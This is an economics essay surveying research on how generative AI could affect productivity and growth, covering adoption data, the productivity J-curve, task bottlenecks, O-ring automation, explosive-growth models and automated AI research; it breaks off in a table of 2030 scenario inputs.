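For most tasks, some workers use AI and many don't. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) showed respondents the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they perform and which of those they use AI for. For two-fifths of tasks, more than 20 percent of the workers who do the task use AI for it. That share does not exceed 70 percent for any task. Colleagues with nearly the same job therefore often differ in whether they use AI at all.

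Exposure ratings explain only part of these differences, between 7 and 44 percent of the variation in use between tasks, depending on the rating. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their high exposure ratings would predict. Bick and colleagues think modest technical skills and privacy rules may be holding them back. Arnon's forecast depends heavily on this kind of work, since office and administrative jobs are the most exposed group in it.

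The survey also casts doubt on exposure measures based on records of AI conversations. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations fall under the task "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4 percent of workers have an occupation whose official task list includes it. Most people edit as part of another task, such as preparing a legal brief, and software that classifies the conversation has no record of the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues conclude that such records are probably a poor guide to which occupations use AI. Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of observed exposure uses such records, which makes its ranking of occupations less certain.

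People who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that people first make the effort to learn AI for one task with an obvious benefit, and that each further task then takes little extra effort. If so, the share of hours spent using AI could keep rising even after the number of users levels off.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. The best-known case is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share did not reach half until about 20 years later.

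At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The motor turned the same overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts, so the machines had to stay near the shafts. The large gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in cheaper single-storey buildings. This required new buildings, engineers who understood the new layout, and often a reason to scrap equipment that still worked. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

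Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave one explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When firms adopt a major new technology, they also have to redesign procedures and retrain staff. This work is an investment because it pays off later, but national statistics mostly don't count it as output.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees and sales of $10 million a year assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI, and sales fall to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent because the statistics don't count the $1 million the firm has invested in new procedures. When the work is finished, all 100 employees return to serving customers and sales reach $11.5 million. Measured productivity has risen 28 percent from its low, but only 15 percent from its original level. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, so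 measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such investment connected with computers would have put American total factor productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a Census Bureau working paper, uses data from 2017 and 2021 to study older kinds of AI in American factories. It finds that AI lowered productivity and profits in the short run and improved performance later. Factories that adopted it also bought more robots and held more half-finished goods, which fits the idea that they were changing how they worked. Office staff can start using a chatbot without such changes, so the early losses from generative AI may be smaller.

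The J-curve can easily be misused to excuse weak productivity growth. Weak growth could mean that firms are making investments the statistics miss, or that AI isn't helping much. Telling which is true requires separate evidence of the investments, such as staff time spent on reorganisation.

### How fast AI could spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will take decades to develop. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Even if methods improve very quickly, laws and the habits of people and organisations change slowly. Where mistakes are dangerous, AI needs to be shown to work before people rely on it. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which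 many American hospitals used although it missed about two-thirds of cases in an independent test. They also point out that although about 40 percent of Americans used generative AI in 2024, this use amounted to at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

Imas adds in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that participants in trials often receive training and use AI for a well-defined task, while employees may have to work out for themselves how and when to use it. In one survey, only 36 percent of employees felt properly trained.

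AI may well spread faster than electricity did, because most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, whereas factories had to install wiring and motors. AI can also help with its own installation, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's databases or by teaching employees to use it. A sufficiently able agent could perhaps use the same email and programs as a human contractor, so the firm would barely need to reorganise. But many of the slowest steps would remain. AI can draft a new approval procedure, but managers still have to agree on who is responsible when it goes wrong, and a regulator may take a year to accept it.

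Data on the number of users suggest that adoption has been fast. Bick, Blandin and Deming find that workers took up generative AI as quickly as the personal computer, measuring each from its first mass-market product. Arnon's adoption curve is based on past technologies that 40 to 50 percent of workers were using after ten years. Generative AI reached 45 percent about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

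Use within the working day is growing more slowly. The share of work hours spent using AI rose from 4.1 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. It will reach a quarter of all work hours in early 2032 if it keeps growing by about 28 percent a year, or in about 2041 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year. Seven quarters of data are too few to tell which is more likely, and better agents could change the pace.

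Firms have recently predicted their own use of AI well. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026 about 21 percent did, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis study reported by TechInformed. In 2023 firms were too optimistic. They expected use to grow by a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14 percent.

### The bottleneck limit

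Even if every firm used AI for everything AI can do, the remaining tasks would limit output. Suppose that a clinic has ten employees, three who write up medical notes and seven who treat patients. AI takes over the notes at no cost, and the three retrain to treat patients. The clinic can then treat 10/7, or about 1.43, times as many people as before, and even perfect note-writing software can't raise that number further.

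The clinic needs notes and treatment in fixed proportions, so the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is zero. In most of the economy buyers have some choice. When one thing becomes cheap they buy more of it, and this raises the limit. To calculate how much, Korinek and colleagues use a standard formula for the cost of one unit of output:

*P* = (Σ *ωᵢcᵢ*^(1−*σ*))^(1/(1−*σ*))

Here *ωᵢ* is the share of spending that went to task *i* before AI, and *cᵢ* is the task's cost relative to its cost before AI. At the start every *cᵢ* is 1 and the shares add up to 1, so *P* is also 1. Now suppose AI makes tasks with a combined share *s* completely free. If *σ* is below one, the exponent 1 − *σ* is positive, so those tasks drop out of the sum and leave 1 − *s*:

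*P* = (1 − *s*)^(1/(1−*σ*))

If the price of inputs stays the same, output per unit of input is the inverse of this cost. It can therefore rise at most to

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−*σ*))

times its original level. For *s* = 0.3 the limit is 1.43 at *σ* = 0, as in the clinic, and 0.7^(−2), or 2.04, at *σ* = 0.5.

| Share of costs that become free | Limit at *σ* = 0 | Limit at *σ* = 0.5 | Limit at *σ* = 0.8 |
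|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.69 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 2.04 | 5.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |

When *σ* is one or more, output can grow without limit because buyers shift so much of their spending to the free tasks.

The formula applies only if workers and capital can move freely to the remaining tasks. If the clinic's three note-writers can't learn to treat patients, it treats no more people than before. When no inputs can move, the limit falls to (1 − *s*)^(−*σ*/(1−*σ*)). For *s* = 0.3 and *σ* = 0.5, this is 1.43 instead of 2.04, so the maximum gain is 43 percent instead of 104 percent. Almost three-fifths of the larger gain therefore depends on people and equipment moving to other tasks. If millions of office workers have to become nurses or electricians, the gain will probably stay well below 104 percent for years.

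Low adoption limits AI's economic effect much as a bottleneck does. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario for 2030, firms use AI for 40 percent of the work in 30 percent of tasks. With a labour share of 0.6, this work accounts for 7.2 percent of all costs. Even if AI did it for free, output per unit of input would rise by at most 16 percent, because people would still do everything else the old way.

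The model probably overstates how much of a constraint slow adopters are. It assumes that a contract review with AI and one without are no easier to substitute for each other than two different tasks. But if one law firm reviews contracts with AI at half the price, many clients will switch to it. Competition could therefore overcome low adoption faster than it overcomes a real shortage of work that AI can't do.

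### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links." Computers can invert a matrix, a laborious calculation, almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, as Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Once this decision takes most of the time, further improvements in computing add little.

The same happens to spending. The next table uses the cost formula with *σ* = 0.5 and tasks that account for 30 percent of costs before AI.

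| Cost of these tasks relative to before | Output per unit of input | Share of spending on these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 30% |
| One-tenth | 1.58 | 12% |
| One-hundredth | 1.88 | 4% |
| One-thousandth | 1.99 | 1% |
| Zero | 2.04 | 0% |

The first tenfold fall in cost raises output by 58 percent, the second by another 19 percent and the third by only 6 percent. By then almost all spending goes to tasks that AI hasn't improved. Similarly, farming employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now, because people didn't eat many times more as food became cheaper to produce. Even a huge improvement in farming today would add little to American GDP.

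Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a growth model around weak links and fitted it to American history. They found that automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk. Since that growth was fairly steady, AI would have to automate work faster than earlier machines did, or improve it more, to speed growth up. The estimate of about half depends on their assumption that the tasks firms newly automate are, on average, the ones with the highest labour costs.

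Their forecasts vary widely. In one, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 (cited in Coey, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026). In their fastest scenario, where AI improves everything as quickly as computer chips have improved, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 (Bayesian Investor, *weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026).

Weak links can therefore delay rapid growth without preventing it, because the share of work that AI can do isn't fixed. At *σ* = 0.5, making the tasks that account for half of all costs free multiplies output by at most 4. Raising that share from 50 to 90 percent multiplies output by another 25. Because most of the gain comes from the later automation, Jones thinks the vast majority of weak links have to disappear before growth accelerates much. Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least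 30 percent by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner, so they disagree partly about what AI and robots will be able to do. Economists also disagree about whether automation could remove bottlenecks fast enough to make growth explosive, which Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas doubt.

### What is known about the elasticity

The limit depends heavily on *σ*, and the evidence for the value of *σ* is thin. Korinek and colleagues take 0.5 from a 2022 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. That paper's value is based on an estimate by Anders Humlum, who measured substitution between three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates based on occupations are above one, and at those values the limit disappears.

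Jones and Tonetti estimate *σ* more indirectly, starting from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which economists have studied much more. When machines become cheaper, firms can give them tasks that people used to do, and can also produce more of what machines already make. The elasticity between capital and labour reflects both responses, while *σ* reflects only the second, so *σ* should be smaller. Most estimates for capital and labour are below one, and Jones and Tonetti settle on a *σ* below 0.5.

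I find this the better argument for a value below one, but neither method measures substitution between the tasks AI can do and those it can't. Substitution probably gets easier over time. A hospital that gets free software this year still needs the same nurses. Over 20 years, it might redesign care so that patients monitor themselves at home and need fewer nursing hours. A low *σ* is therefore easier to defend for a forecast to 2030 than for one to 2050.

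### Bottlenecks inside a job

A single job can have bottlenecks too. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a drummer, who isn't much use to a band if he is only mostly on the beat. The economist Michael Kremer developed a theory of such work in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one badly done task ruins the rest.

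Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, added AI to this theory. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose a consultant spends two hours a day on each of four tasks: collecting data, analysing it, writing and advising the client. Two hours' work on a task gives it a quality of 1, and quality rises in proportion to the time spent. The value of the day's work is the four qualities multiplied together. AI can do any of the tasks at quality 1, as well as the consultant does in two hours.

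| Tasks AI performs | Consultant's hours on each remaining task | Value of the day's work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | – | 1 |

When AI does three tasks and the consultant does the fourth, the day's work is worth four times what it would be if AI did everything. The firm has good reason to keep the consultant, and may pay them more than before. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise labour income, and that exposure scores that add up tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

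The example exaggerates the effect, since a report rarely becomes four times as good because someone spends four times as long on it. Higher pay also isn't guaranteed. If many people can do the remaining task, competition between them holds wages down, and if clients want only twice as much consulting, the firms need fewer consultants. The protection ends abruptly, because once AI does the last task well enough, the firm no longer needs the consultant, even if AI improved only slightly that year.

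Some evidence suggests that the arrangement of tasks matters as well as their number. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* finds that AI tends to perform adjacent steps, and that people use it less in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered among steps it can't. This supports the criticism of average exposure scores, but the paper doesn't test whether workers who keep the last task earn more.

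## The case for explosive growth and the case against it

Bottlenecks hold output back only while there are tasks AI can't do. People who predict double-digit growth expect AI and robots to take over nearly all work, or to speed up research so much that technology across the economy improves at an unprecedented rate.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, compare this with two bolder predictions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more within the decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, though two doublings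 within the decade would need only 15 percent a year.

These predictions assume AI that can do far more than help office workers. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) describes Amodei as expecting AI to compress decades of scientific progress into a few years while firms spend trillions of dollars a year on infrastructure. Aschenbrenner assumes that AI can do an AI researcher's whole job. Hundreds of millions of copies would then make a decade's progress in AI methods within about a year, and the resulting systems would go on to solve robotics.

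### Machines that replace all labour

Investment alone can't sustain fast growth today because of diminishing returns to capital. A delivery firm with nine drivers, for example, gains nothing from a tenth van. If vans drove themselves and machines built the vans, twice as many machines would produce twice as much. The economy could then grow quickly by turning part of its output into more machines, even if nobody invented anything new.

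The growth rate follows from three numbers. Let *s* be the share of output that people save and invest, *v* the capital-output ratio (the value of machines and buildings needed to produce one dollar of output a year), and *δ* the share of capital that wears out each year. With a capital stock *K*, output is *K*/*v*. The economy adds *sK*/*v* of new capital each year and loses *δK*, so capital and output both grow at

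growth = *s*/*v* − *δ*

| Investment share | Capital-output ratio | Depreciation | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5 | 5% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 2 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 25% | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 25% | 2 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 56% | 2 | 10% | 18% |

At a ratio of 3.5, an economy without any human work would grow about as fast as the American economy does now. If people invest a quarter of output, Amodei's 10 to 15 percent growth requires a ratio between about 1.7 and 1.25, and Aschenbrenner's 30 percent requires 0.7.

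The ratio depends on the cost of the machines that replace workers. A hypothetical AI accountant that needs $20,000 of chips and power equipment and does $60,000 of work a year has a ratio of one-third. A hypothetical robot that costs $300,000 and does $30,000 of cleaning a year has a ratio of ten. An economy that needs both could fall almost anywhere in the table, and nobody knows what robots able to do all physical work would cost.

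The last row is the source of the 18 percent yearly growth in Korinek and Suh's scenario. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, a note for the foundation Coefficient Giving, Latham-Proença (2026) explains that each dollar of capital in the scenario produces 50 cents of output a year, and households respond to the high returns by investing 56 percent of all output. He uses the 18 percent as a benchmark but says it is not an empirical estimate. He made no estimate of his own because he had no credible figure for how productive a fully automated capital stock would be.

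He also estimates growth under partial automation by interpolating between 2 percent growth today and 18 percent with full automation. If machines take over 75 percent of the work people do now, growth reaches 12.1 percent, and at 50 percent it reaches 7.7 percent. In the production function behind these figures, machines keep accumulating while the number of workers doesn't, so over several decades growth falls back towards the rate at which people themselves become more productive. The function's elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, which removes the bottleneck limit. At 0.5, partial automation would add less.

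Land, energy and minerals could take over as the limit on growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives two reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and people use less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the earth as sunlight. If the resource share stayed at 5 percent and machines earned the rest, each percentage point of growth in total factor productivity (TFP) would eventually produce 1/0.05, or 20, points of output growth, compared with about 1.5 today, when capital earns only about a third of income. But if production couldn't use fewer resources per unit of output, the resource share would rise and growth would slow. Sunlight is also a very distant limit, and over the next 15 years the time it takes to build power stations and open mines matters more.

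The economist Pascual Restrepo considers an economy in which computers can do all relevant work. He argues that computing resources are finite at any moment, so output can grow without limit only if the resources going into essential tasks grow too. Even very capable AI runs on chips that must be manufactured and powered.

### Automated research

Full automation of production multiplies machines of a given quality. Automated research would make them better. Growth economists describe research with an equation for *A*, the stock of ideas, usually measured by productivity:

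growth of *A* = *ν* *R*^*λ* *A*^(*φ*−1)

*R* is the amount of research, and *ν* is a constant that sets the scale. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and if it is lower, they make less than twice as many because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent *φ* describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. When *φ* is below 1, growth slows unless research keeps increasing, because each percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

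The historical record fits a *φ* below 1. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson pointed out that the number of researchers had grown exponentially for 80 years while the growth rate of income per person stayed constant. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* uses this result to argue against forecasts of an explosion.

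AI could change the equation by making *R* depend on *A*. If better software lets the same chips do twice as much research, research input doubles whenever the quality of the software doubles. Putting *R* = *cA* into the equation, where *c* is a constant, gives

growth of *A* = *νc*^*λ* *A*^(*λ*+*φ*−1)

The exponent is positive if *λ* is greater than 1 − *φ*, and growth then accelerates as ideas accumulate. If *λ* is 0.8 and 1 − *φ* is 0.5, each doubling of *A* raises its growth rate by 23 percent. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes less than ten months, and *A* becomes infinite in the model after a little over five years. Economists call this a singularity. In practice, growth would become so fast that something outside the model would have to stop it. If 1 − *φ* is 1.1 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 19 percent, even though AI does all the research.

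Assuming that *λ* is 1, Bloom and his co-authors estimated 1 − *φ* at 3.1 for the American economy as a whole, which means that after each doubling of productivity, the same percentage gain takes about nine times as much research. Their estimate for computer chips was 0.2, so each doubling raises the research needed by only 15 percent. By these estimates, chip research would easily pass the test for accelerating growth, but research in the economy as a whole would fail it by a wide margin. An explosion across the whole economy would therefore need research input to grow much faster than productivity, which could happen if firms spent their rising income on ever more AI researchers.

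No estimate settles whether improvements in AI software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for a loop in which AI designs better chips and about 80 percent for one in which AI produces more of them. These are judgements about AI progress, not GDP. An AI system could become ten times as efficient each year while hospitals and building sites improved slowly.

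Trammell and Korinek draw the same distinction between research and production. In their review of growth models, fully automating production raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Automating only research may not, because some parts of the research process could remain slow. In an interview for Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, Trammell adds that the debate relies too heavily on the ideas equation, in which only a lack of research holds technology back.

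### What the growth models predict

Much of the recent debate builds on *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which reviews whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. It gives three reasons why AI might. First, firms could expand an AI workforce much faster than a human population grows. Second, automating many tasks within a few years would sharply raise output in that time. Third, there are increasing returns to scale. Twice as many workers with twice as much equipment can produce twice as much with existing ideas, and they also come up with more new ideas, so output more than doubles. This effect accelerated growth until richer societies began having fewer children, and higher output no longer led to more people. With an AI workforce, higher output would again lead to more workers, because it would pay for more AI.

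Erdil and Besiroglu then examine nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth, although an early version of the paper also said that high confidence in explosive growth was not warranted. They reply to the bottleneck objection that even a limited gain means rapid growth if it arrives quickly. At an elasticity of 0.5, for instance, making 30 percent of tasks free can at most double output. If that doubling takes four years, the economy grows by 19 percent a year, and if it takes 20 years, by 3.5 percent. In either case, growth then slows unless AI takes on more tasks.

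In Epoch AI's GATE model, investors buy computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks, and the higher output pays for still more computing power. Potlogea and Ho were surprised to find that growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI had automated only 30 percent of tasks, while growth above 30 percent required automating 50 to 70 percent. These results show that explosive growth doesn't require AI to do every task. They are weaker evidence that such growth is near, because they depend on how quickly additional computing power turns into automated work.

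Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model automated research together with the rest of the economy. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better chips speed up work on software. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so a field that could not sustain explosive growth alone can still be part of it. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

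The six years depend on an assumption that favours fast growth. The main model in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* sets the elasticity of substitution at one, so slow human tasks can't hold the others back. The four economists accept that such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They add that when the feedback is only just strong enough to make growth explosive in the mathematical sense, growth may stay fairly ordinary for many decades before the effect on output becomes large.

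Jones and Tonetti allow for automated research too, but in their model weak links limit its effect on growth. To estimate the pace of past automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines took over in each year, a step they call "heroic". Coey objects that new ideas in their model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at their bottlenecks. The model also leaves out AI that improves itself. Both omissions make rapid growth look less likely than it is. But an incentive to remove a bottleneck doesn't guarantee that anyone can. Firms have had good reason for a century to improve slow work such as nursing and construction, with modest results so far.

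### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies are the best place to look for early signs of automated research because they have the newest models and a strong reason to use them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

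Even if the estimate is right and AI leads 26 percent of the work, research would go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast as before. That limit assumes that the 26 percent takes no time and that people do the other 74 percent no faster. If AI led 90 percent, the same calculation would give a tenfold speed-up. The rise within six months therefore matters more than the current level, provided that the remaining work is no harder to hand over to AI.

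Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI research gets harder every year and help from AI is keeping progress steady. However, the October finding rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave his view in an interview.

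A third piece of evidence is about choosing experiments. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

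The result matters because having more AI researchers would not increase some inputs to research, such as computing power for experiments. If AI can learn as much from fewer experiments, a shortage of computing power limits research less. But eight problems are a small sample, and choosing experiments is only part of research. Models were weaker at other parts in Epoch AI's tests on its own work.

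AI's effect on science is less clear outside AI companies. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which natural scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5 percent. More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the difference in publications doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output. The narrower range of topics suggests that some of the additional work duplicates what others are doing, which means a lower *λ* in the ideas equation. Specialised AI can have the opposite effect. After DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of proteins, basic research increased on those whose structure had been unknown.

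None of these measurements shows whether *λ* exceeds 1 − *φ* for AI software. A direct test would compare the leading models' rate of improvement with the amount of human work, AI work and computing power used to improve them. DeepMind's steady index comes closest to such a test, and it gave no sign of acceleration up to October.

### What counts as a precedent

Sceptics and proponents also draw on different periods of history. In his review of Davidson's 2021 report, the economist Benjamin Jones points out that growth at the technological frontier has risen by about three percentage points in the past, and never by 30. Besiroglu replies in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that growth is much faster now than before the industrial revolution, and that farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers did, which suggests that large accelerations are rare but normal.

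Besiroglu also cites poorer countries that grew by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. Their growth shows that an economy can build factories, roads and power stations at that pace, but not that it can invent that quickly, because these countries could copy existing technology. Growth of 30 percent a year would also be much faster than theirs, doubling output in under three years. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at about 65 percent, while his opponent in the debate, the economist Matt Clancy, put it at 10 to 20 percent. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that such gaps may come less from beliefs about AI than from the beliefs people start with.

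### The five assumptions

Moll and Imas accept much of what proponents say about AI itself. They think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, and they agree that standard growth theory allows growth of 10 percent or even 100 percent. They doubt that it will happen within 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Moll has also bet money against growth of 15 percent in any year through 2033. In their view, double-digit growth requires five things:

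1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI has automated.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. Automated research makes technology grow explosively.

The more conditions explosive growth requires, the less likely it is. If each of the five had a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But the conditions aren't independent, because AI that could do all work in the economy could also do research. Someone who accepts fast automation therefore has to give the last condition better odds too.

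**Fast automation throughout the economy.** In Latham-Proença's model, growth depends heavily on how fast automation spreads. He assumes that automation takes 15 years from its first large effects to completion. Software and AI research could change within a few years, but he allows roughly another decade for factories, power supply, regulation and the reorganisation of firms. By his formulas, growth passes 10 percent almost nine years after the takeoff begins, and output is 3.7 times as large after 15 years. If the transition takes 30 years, growth doesn't pass 10 percent for almost 18 years, which is outside the period Moll and Imas consider. If machines only ever take over half of the work people do now, growth never passes 10 percent.

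So even a forecaster who expects full automation can agree with Moll and Imas about the next 15 years. The slowest parts of automation are physical, and we have little evidence about them because the rapid progress of recent years has been in software. Regulation could slow automation further. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, accepts that strict rules could prevent explosive growth, but considers this unlikely because so many people would profit from using AI and the cost of developing it keeps falling. This argument is stronger for software than for hospitals or power stations, which can't easily operate without a permit.

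**Explosive growth depends on continued spending on automated goods.** Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of each kind of output, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose the output of automated goods grows by 50 percent a year and everything else grows by 1 percent. If automated goods make up 10 percent of spending, GDP grows by 5.9 percent; if they make up 30 percent, it grows by 15.7 percent. Successful automation tends to reduce that share, as it did in farming, which fell from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, according to a comment by Benjamin Jones quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*.

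In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects that as people get richer, they will spend more on things they value partly because a person provides them, such as care, teaching or live performance. AI can't automate these, however capable it is, because a machine's version would be a different product. A large part of the economy would then grow slowly because people prefer human providers.

Proponents reasonably reply that consumers aren't the only buyers. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build machines but can't fully replace people in consumer services. Investment, which counts towards GDP, can then grow very fast even while the need for human workers limits growth in consumption. Living standards would rise much less than GDP.

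In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output. The consumer market would shrink relative to the economy, and so would the returns that fund AI innovation. Explosive growth could therefore weaken the innovation that helps drive it.

Explosive growth may require a high rate of investment. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, with their figures for machine productivity and depreciation, growth is 18 percent if people invest 56 percent of output but only 2.5 percent if they invest 25 percent. Trammell and Korinek think automation could raise or lower the saving rate. People may save more or less when interest rates rise, and income may shift to owners of capital who save a lot or to retirees who prefer to spend. But under standard assumptions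 about how people weigh present against future consumption, they show that saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration once machines keep getting better at building machines. This addresses the worry that nobody would want to invest, but only over the long run. In the first years, investors have to believe that demand will be there, and those who expect 4 percent growth won't build the capacity needed for 20 percent growth.

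**Cyber incidents.** The condition that AI-driven incidents destroy no economic value is too strict if taken literally, because an economy can lose some value every year and still grow fast. In the formula for full automation, destruction acts like extra depreciation. If attacks ruined 5 percent of the capital stock each year, growth of 20 percent would fall to 15 percent. A single large outage would lower output for a time without changing the growth rate afterwards. The danger to growth is greater if attacks make firms unwilling to give AI access to their systems, or if governments respond with strict limits on AI. Automation would then spread more slowly, and the loss could far exceed the direct damage.

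Research may contribute less to growth than many people suppose. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that private and public research spending added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity growth, and explains only 20 percent of labour productivity growth since 1988. About half of labour productivity growth came from more capital per worker, and much of the rest from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge. If automation made research's contribution ten times as large, growth would rise by 3.6 points. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it would take American growth to about 6 percent, not 15. The estimate may miss long-run effects, since much of today's capital consists of machines that earlier research made possible.

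Double-digit growth doesn't strictly require automated research, however. Korinek and Suh get 18 percent growth from machines whose productivity stays the same, so the theory doesn't require all five of the conditions that Moll and Imas say must hold. Cheap robots and very high investment could be enough without a research explosion. But robots that can do most physical work cheaply don't exist yet, and much faster research is the likeliest way to get them within 15 years. A research explosion alone would also take time to raise GDP, because a better design for a factory or a power station adds to output only after someone has built it.

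## Scenarios and expert forecasts

Forecasts of 4, 15 and 30 percent growth are hard to compare because they differ in both their models and their assumptions about AI. Korinek and colleagues addressed this by building one model of the American economy up to 2030 and running it with three sets of assumptions. Karger and colleagues instead asked economists, AI experts and others how much growth they expect, both overall and under different rates of AI progress.

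### Five inputs and three scenarios

The model divides jobs into two groups, and AI directly affects only one of them, the mental occupations. These are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. Each scenario consists mainly of five numbers.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
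| Adoption share | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use (logarithm) | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automation | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for workers per automated task | as in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

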